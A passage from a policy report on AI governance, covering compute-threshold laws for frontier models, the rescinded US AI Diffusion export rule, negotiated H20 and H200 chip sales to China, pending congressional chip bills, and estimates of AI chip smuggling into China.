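| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Regulator | Maximum penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
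| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus criteria on the technology and its risk | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; prepare for incidents; send results to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |

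The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover can be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. Disclosure may still have some effect, because the attorney general can sue a company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it.

SB 53 is clearly aimed at systemic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers developers' internal use of their models, which the EU may have left out. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But neither California nor New York can approve or forbid a training run.

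### How many models the thresholds cover

When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, only a few models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and none was publicly known to have used more than 10^26. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. It estimated that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, had taken between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, putting the model over the American threshold as well.

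The number of models above 10^25 can only have risen since those totals were compiled, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold within months. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Outsiders can't make an exact count for late 2026 because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so analysts have to infer it from hardware, spending and performance.

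Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European threshold already covered more than that by mid-2025. They also report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute kept growing at that pace for three years after GPT-4, the largest training runs of early 2026 would use 64 to 125 times as much, or more than 10^27 FLOP. The European threshold would then be less than 1 percent of the compute used in those runs, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be less than 10 percent.

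One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 3 as the largest, the threshold would be about 4 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer couldn't know in advance whether a competitor's next model would raise the threshold enough to exempt its own. Erben and colleagues also suggest reviews twice a year.

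### Is training compute a good guide to risk?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments' existing thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk. Her employer had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but later models have given her argument a good deal of support.

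DeepSeek's V3 is probably the clearest example. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and reported in January 2025 that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. The company said the extra training cost $294,000. A regulator looking only at training compute would have had no reason to notice R1, one of the most capable models of that winter.

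Better algorithms make this a general problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, so the performance that took GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 would have needed less than 10^24 FLOP by early 2026. The plausible range for each halving is 5 to 14 months, but even the slowest rate would cut the requirement to about a sixth over three years.

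Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the successful attempts, makes total training compute harder to count. California explicitly includes it. But much of the computation goes into generating attempts, at about two operations per weight for each token, and the developer may train the model on only some of them. If the model generates ten tokens for each token trained on, generation takes 20 operations per weight and training takes 6, so counting only the training step omits 77 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues name this kind of "inference-style" computation as one reason why the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened. The training total also excludes compute that a model uses for longer reasoning when people use it.

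Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on ability at very little cost. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to train a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By DeepSeek's figures, the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a difficult mathematics contest. Its training also took well under 10^25 FLOP. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, so it would apply to serious commercial efforts but not to cheap copies.

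Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept many of these points in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), and reply that compute should serve only as a first filter. Regulators should then evaluate the model itself to decide what precautions it needs. Compute suits the first step because it can be estimated before training starts, costs little to measure, and excludes nearly all developers, who could not afford a training run above the threshold. Other indicators lack at least one of these advantages. Test results, for instance, are available only once the model exists, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test.

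This is a good defence of the European design, where a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that the filter misses, but a weaker one of the California and New York laws, which have no such procedure. A model like R1 would fall outside both state laws, however dangerous it proved, until the legislatures changed the definitions. A filter for the most capable models also does little to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. To do that, the threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improved, until it covered far more models than any agency could examine.

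Erben and colleagues, including Heim, acknowledge that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while a regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it. They prefer 10^26, which means accepting that older capabilities will spread without oversight.

### Who can check the figures

The rules cover different models. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, has systemic risk, but the model falls below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations. New York exempts developers with little revenue, however large their models. A company that sells worldwide will probably follow the strictest rule for most purposes, but one that stays out of the European market can avoid the EU's lower threshold.

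All these laws also depend on what developers choose to report. A notice to the Commission contains the provider's own estimate and the method used to reach it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both the weights-and-tokens figure and the hardware figure, so that officials can look for inconsistencies. This would catch careless mistakes but not a developer that understated both figures, because all the inputs come from the same company.

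They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That test would flag DeepSeek's V3, but it can't distinguish a false compute figure from a better algorithm. As algorithms improve, an unusual result becomes weaker evidence of false reporting.

Hardware would provide a more independent check. Officials could check the training runs that developers declare against cloud companies' billing records and a list of large clusters. However, Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act authorises the EU to obtain cloud companies' records. Most of the relevant chips are also outside the EU, and a European official has no right to inspect a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. American state regulators have the same problem with runs in other countries. The open letter of November 2026 asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about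 compute, which it evidently still lacked.

Someone inside the company may be the most practical source of information about undeclared training runs. The AI Office has opened a secure inbox where engineers and contractors can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. Such channels work only if somebody knows how much compute was really used and is willing to risk reporting it.

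## From a worldwide licence system to negotiated chip sales, 2025 and 2026

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not limit how many AI chips a friendly or neutral country could buy. The Biden administration tried to set a limit in January 2025, a week before it left office. The Trump administration dropped the plan and has since negotiated chip sales with Nvidia, the Gulf states and Beijing, one product and one buyer at a time. By December 2026 Congress was close to writing part of the policy into law.

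### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to send chips in the strictest category to any country. Exceptions divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members, formed the most trusted group. A company based in one of these countries could buy chips without a licence after certifying that it would neither pass them to anyone outside the group nor rent outsiders enough computing power to train a very large model. China, Russia, the other members of Country Group D:5, and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, got a quota.

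The default quota for each country was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for the three years from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau would normally approve licences until the country reached its quota, and refuse them after that. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could get up to twice the default quota.

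| Limit in the rule | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default quota for a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The Bureau meant the quotas to allow any model short of the most advanced, but they allowed more than that. The rule treated models trained with 10^26 or more operations as dangerous. A government that put its whole quota into one cluster could have reached that threshold, because 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

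Small orders needed no licence if the buyer purchased directly from the exporter. They also did not count towards the quota, which the Bureau calculated from the licences it issued. This spared universities and hospitals a lot of paperwork, but it also meant that ten front companies could together have bought 17,000 H100s without a licence. The exporter did have to notify the Bureau of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

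Operators of large data centres could apply for approval in advance. A company from the trusted group could get a single authorisation to build anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. It could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing outside the trusted group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. Companies from other countries could apply as national operators, with the limits in the table. The Bureau set these limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A national operator also needed an arrangement between its government and the United States.

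In return, approved operators took on unusually detailed duties. They had to:

- report twice a year how many controlled chips they held at each site, and account for any they had lost or resold;
- let the Bureau audit their records and buildings;
- keep windows out of server rooms, and either patrol the site around the clock or install an intrusion alarm that guards would answer within 15 minutes;
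- exclude from unescorted access anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of a D:5 country;
- install software and hardware to detect tampering with the chips;
- dispose of old chips in a way that officials could verify.

The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private. The Bureau would presume denial of licences to export these weights outside the trusted group, because a single theft could spread a model permanently. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained on US-controlled chips.

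Storage conditions also applied. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the restriction covered any interface that could send out more than about 127 kilobytes a second.

The control exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best published one. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone released a stronger open model.

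### How close it came to worldwide oversight

The AI Diffusion rule went further than any other measure towards the capacities that Sastry and colleagues described. Its licences, certificates and six-monthly counts would have given one agency much of the information in the chip registry they proposed. Its quotas allocated computing power between countries. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval and therefore its supply of chips.

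Its purpose was also broader than the 2022 rule's. The Bureau still wanted to keep China from obtaining advanced models through third countries, but it also worried about terrorists obtaining stolen model weights. It argued that slower diffusion would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread. This systemic-risk argument is close to the review's case for using compute governance to buy time.

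The rule still left large gaps. It did not restrict what American companies could train at home, where most of the leading developers are, and it allowed customers everywhere to use advanced models over the internet. In the trusted group, a buyer's certificate had to go to the Bureau only after purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The system also depended on one government's control of the chip supply. Other countries had no part in setting the quotas and could turn to Chinese chips once these became good enough.

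### Objections, non-enforcement and rescission

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as the Bureau announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The company had a clear interest in doing so, since the rule would have limited how many chips it could sell in most of the world. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports that US allies and other technology companies argued that the rule would hurt American competitiveness and innovation. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, including Anthropic, which wanted tighter limits on small orders.

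The choice of trusted countries was the hardest part of the rule to defend. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that the trusted group left out friendly states such as Iceland and Israel, and much of the EU. Seventeen of the 27 EU members were in the middle group, even though goods move freely within the single market. Poland, for example, had a quota, while Germany did not. Smuggling risk may well differ between the two, but the rule's text did not show how the Bureau had assessed individual countries.

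On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The announcement did not change the regulations. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), the rule was still in the federal code a year later, and the Bureau had to remind exporters that the older controls, including those on Chinese-owned companies abroad, still applied.

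The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the worldwide licensing rule was formally rescinded only by a new rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the small-order exception and the scheme for approved data centres. The new rule replaced them with narrower controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies and on shipments to a few countries. For the previous 18 months, the most ambitious rule on AI hardware had remained law but had no practical effect. Exporters had no replacement to plan around, and officials collected none of the reports the rule required.

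### The H20 and a share of the revenue

The bargaining began with Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speed, to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume sales of rare-earth magnets.

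This was a change in how Washington used the controls. Between April and July, China became able to demand more in return for restoring supplies that American manufacturers needed. The military uses of the chips, which the Bureau had cited to justify the controls, stayed the same.

In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The payment also does nothing for security, since an H20 is just as useful to a Chinese laboratory with or without it. If anything, it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

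Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million. Large orders had not come, partly because Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips.

### The Gulf agreements and the export programme

In the week that it abandoned the AI Diffusion rule, the administration announced agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The largest project was a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus that the Emirati company G42 would build in Abu Dhabi. That is about half the power that Epoch AI later estimated for all the world's AI chips. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

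The security terms followed the pattern of a 2024 deal in which G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment in exchange for investment from Microsoft. The Emirates promised to align their rules with US export controls, prevent diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. Officials then took months to approve the first licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

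A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so either approval exceeded the default quota that the AI Diffusion rule had set for a whole country. The quantities were not very different from what the rule would have allowed an approved national operator, but the conditions differed more. The security duties in the 2025 rule were published in full and applied to every applicant, while the Gulf terms are mostly in agreements and licences that outsiders cannot read. Negotiated conditions may suit a particular buyer better, but they are also easier to relax quietly. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for shipments to the Emirates unless every company involved is on a preapproved list, so the special treatment now has at least some basis in published law.

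An executive order of July 2025 made promoting AI exports a general policy. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies can offer foreign buyers a package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government may support the package with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but the chips still need any export licences the rules require. The programme is meant to get other countries building on American technology before Chinese companies can supply an alternative, whereas the AI Diffusion rule was meant to keep those countries about a year behind the frontier.

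### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The H200's TPP is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, put the decision into regulation. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

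The Bureau named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples that qualify. Makers' published speeds, without sparsity, give these results:

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
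| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is less than half a percent above the TPP of AMD's two chips, so officials had again set a limit to fit existing products. The second limit covers memory speed, which Nvidia had been free to raise in the H20 under the 2023 limits. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published.

Meeting the limits only makes an application eligible for review. The applicant must then satisfy several conditions, the most concrete of which is the volume cap. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance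 would be zero. The exporter must also show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory based and headquartered in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications by testing a sample that it selects itself. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The testing should prevent a seller from passing off a stronger chip as an H200, but it can't show how the buyer will use genuine H200s.

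The Bureau relies on promises and documents for this. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security, and submit the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer needs the Bureau's agreement to transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not listed in the application.

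These lists give Washington information that an outright ban would not. But US officials can do little to check them inside China, and a cloud company's customers change constantly. The visits to Chinese supercomputers in the 1990s had the same weakness, even though there were far fewer machines then.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s to use in Shanghai on better terms than for its data centre in Malaysia, where the presumption of denial remains. Shipments directly from Taiwan to China face the same presumption. To qualify for the new policy, chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first, which allows the government to collect its 25 percent charge.

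The charge is separate from the licensing rule. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 percent import tariff on a narrow band of advanced chips, with exemptions for those that stay in American data centres. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China when they enter the United States for testing. This allowed the administration to collect its share without formally taxing an export.

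### How many H200s went to China

The Bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. Chinese technology companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but in February Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved only small amounts and that Nvidia had earned nothing from them. Nvidia did not know whether China would allow the chips into the country.

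Later sales appear to have been modest too. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region during the three months to October. If these were all H200s, sold at the price of roughly $27,000 that Reuters reported for Chinese buyers, that would be about 89,000 chips. The true number may be much lower, because the total may include other products. Nvidia has since said that it has stopped selling licensed H200s, and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

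### China's responses

China first used its own position in the supply chain in August 2023, when it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. It produces nearly all the world's gallium. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony.

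Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals go into the magnets of electric motors, weapons and chip-making machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to US tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of them. Car factories outside China soon ran short of magnets, which pushed the US towards its July decision on the H20.

The two governments came close to a much wider break that autumn. On 30 September the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). The rule would have closed a loophole that let restricted companies buy through unlisted subsidiaries. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority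 over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. China copied this reach from the US foreign direct product rule, and promised case-by-case review for materials used to make advanced chips.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended some of their controls for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and the rule returns automatically the next day unless the Bureau extends the suspension. China suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November, but kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April. It is unclear whether either government has extended its suspensions.

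China also tried to reduce demand for US chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September reportedly told them to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By November they had barred foreign AI chips from data centres that received state money. In January 2026, within days of the H200 rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in. The government later allowed some purchases, apparently where domestic chips were inadequate.

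The United States also tried to limit demand for Chinese chips. On the day it dropped the AI Diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risked breaking US law, because Huawei had probably made them in violation of export controls. China threatened legal action against companies that followed this guidance. A data-centre owner in a third country could therefore face US penalties for using a Huawei chip and Chinese penalties for refusing one.

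### Do sales keep China dependent?

The administration argues for selling chips to China on the grounds that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, took many years to build, and moving a large model to Huawei's chips takes time and skilled labour. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology, while withholding its best chips. Nvidia and AMD, like ASML, argue that broad restrictions speed up Chinese competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

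Opponents of the sales point to China's shortage of AI chips. A licence for 100,000 H200s would supply at least half as many chips as Kessler estimated Huawei could make in 2025, and most of Huawei's chips were less powerful. Opponents also argue that the H200s could train models for the Chinese army as well as for online retailers, and that the US government would be unlikely to detect military use.

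The effect of American chip sales to China depends largely on whether the imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Chinese factories can't meet demand, and Beijing steers buyers towards the chips they do make, so Huawei keeps its market and the imports add to China's computing power. If Huawei had unsold stock, the imports would take away customers and slow its progress. China's government has evidently heard the argument that imports will make the country dependent on American technology, and is acting to prevent that.

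The argument that chip sales create dependence is stronger for software than for hardware, since a developer who uses even a few Nvidia chips has a reason to stay with CUDA. Still, a strategy that needs Beijing's cooperation is weak, and events in 2025 and 2026 support the opponents of sales on this point. They provide less evidence about the harm from sales, because so few chips were sold.

The bargaining also gave Beijing reason to think that Washington would trade away other controls, since it had already reversed one in return for magnets. Allies could draw the same conclusion, as Dutch critics of the MATCH Act did.

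### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

Congress had tried to intervene earlier with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it after opposition from Nvidia and the White House. The H200 rule kept part of the idea by requiring that Chinese orders not delay American ones.

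The AI Overwatch Act is the main successor. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modelled his version on Congress's review of arms sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China and other countries of concern, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

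David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed criticism that the bill would limit the president's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China, but a joint resolution could only block a licence, not grant one. Even blocking one would be difficult, because the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The 30-day notice might matter more, since it would make each large sale public and allow opponents to contest it.

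The Senate version, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, relies less on review. According to Eastland, it would bar the sale of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said he opposes such sales, so the ban's immediate effect would be to stop him from changing his mind. A ban at that level would not by itself end sales of the H200. The White House helped write the bill's provisions on renting chips abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had still not endorsed the bill in November.

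In July 2026 the Senate put the measure into its defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported chips. The House version had no comparable provisions. Nvidia and AMD lobbied for changes, but their position weakened in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days after admitting to a relationship with a woman whose Singapore company was under investigation for export violations. US intelligence reportedly considered her a Chinese spy, which Beijing called unfounded. Democrats had also just won control of the next Congress, and Hakeem Jeffries, their House leader, promised to work for the chip provisions.

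On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three bills in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported, and people close to the talks said the three bills had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment was likely. As of 4 December 2026, however, negotiators had not released the final text, both chambers still had to vote on it, and none of the three bills was law. If the package does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

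## Chip smuggling and what the export controls have achieved

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Every published total is an estimate from a statistical model built on court cases and news reports.

Smuggling grew quickly after October 2023, when Chinese companies could no longer legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found only limited smuggling but predicted more as Chinese demand rose. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By early 2024, his industry sources were describing large operations that dealt in H100s.

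### Where the figure of 450,000 comes from

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a CSET researcher, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the study. The source is most likely Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a central estimate of 466,000 chips. The other candidate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is less likely because its figure of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 378,000 physical chips. The interview also mentions Epoch AI's model but not ChinaTalk's.

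Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips that left lawful supply chains. Indictments and investigative reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to roughly 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

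The second adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. Epoch AI assumed that about 25 percent of diverted computing power is detected, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, although a note to the study gives the range as 10 to 60 percent. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 percent as at 80 percent.

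The other method starts from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and drew random values for all these inputs many times to produce a range of totals.

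The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale method gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods' results are fairly close, but the methods are not independent because some of the same deals appear in both sets of evidence.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
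| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | None | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| 90 percent range, both years | None | 191,000 to 1,012,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | None | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The oldest of the three is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The later two build on it, so the estimates in the table are not independent. Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents is much higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

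A few large cases also strongly influence these models. Two of them, the Super Micro prosecution and the Megaspeed affair, account for almost nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents before the Super Micro indictment to 312,000 after it.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for around 100,000 chips. However, the gap could have innocent causes, such as goods made in Malaysia reaching China through a third country. Also, not every server contains AI chips.

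Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, around half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These records are evidence that the trade exists and reaches institutions with links to the defence industry, but they can't be used to establish its size.

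### Smuggled chips in China's total

ChinaTalk estimated all the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

| Source of computing power | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
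| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips are 16 percent of the total, or 25 percent of the chips inside China. Epoch AI estimates about a third, mostly because its smuggling figure is higher. Adding its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's figures for lawful imports and Chinese chips also gives a third.

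The number of Chinese-made chips is disputed. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts Huawei's total at about 1.25 million Ascend chips since early 2024, whereas Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 in 2025. Stockpiled TSMC parts may explain some of the gap. If Kessler's figure is closer, smuggling accounts for a larger share of China's computing power than either study found.

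### What prosecutors have proved and alleged

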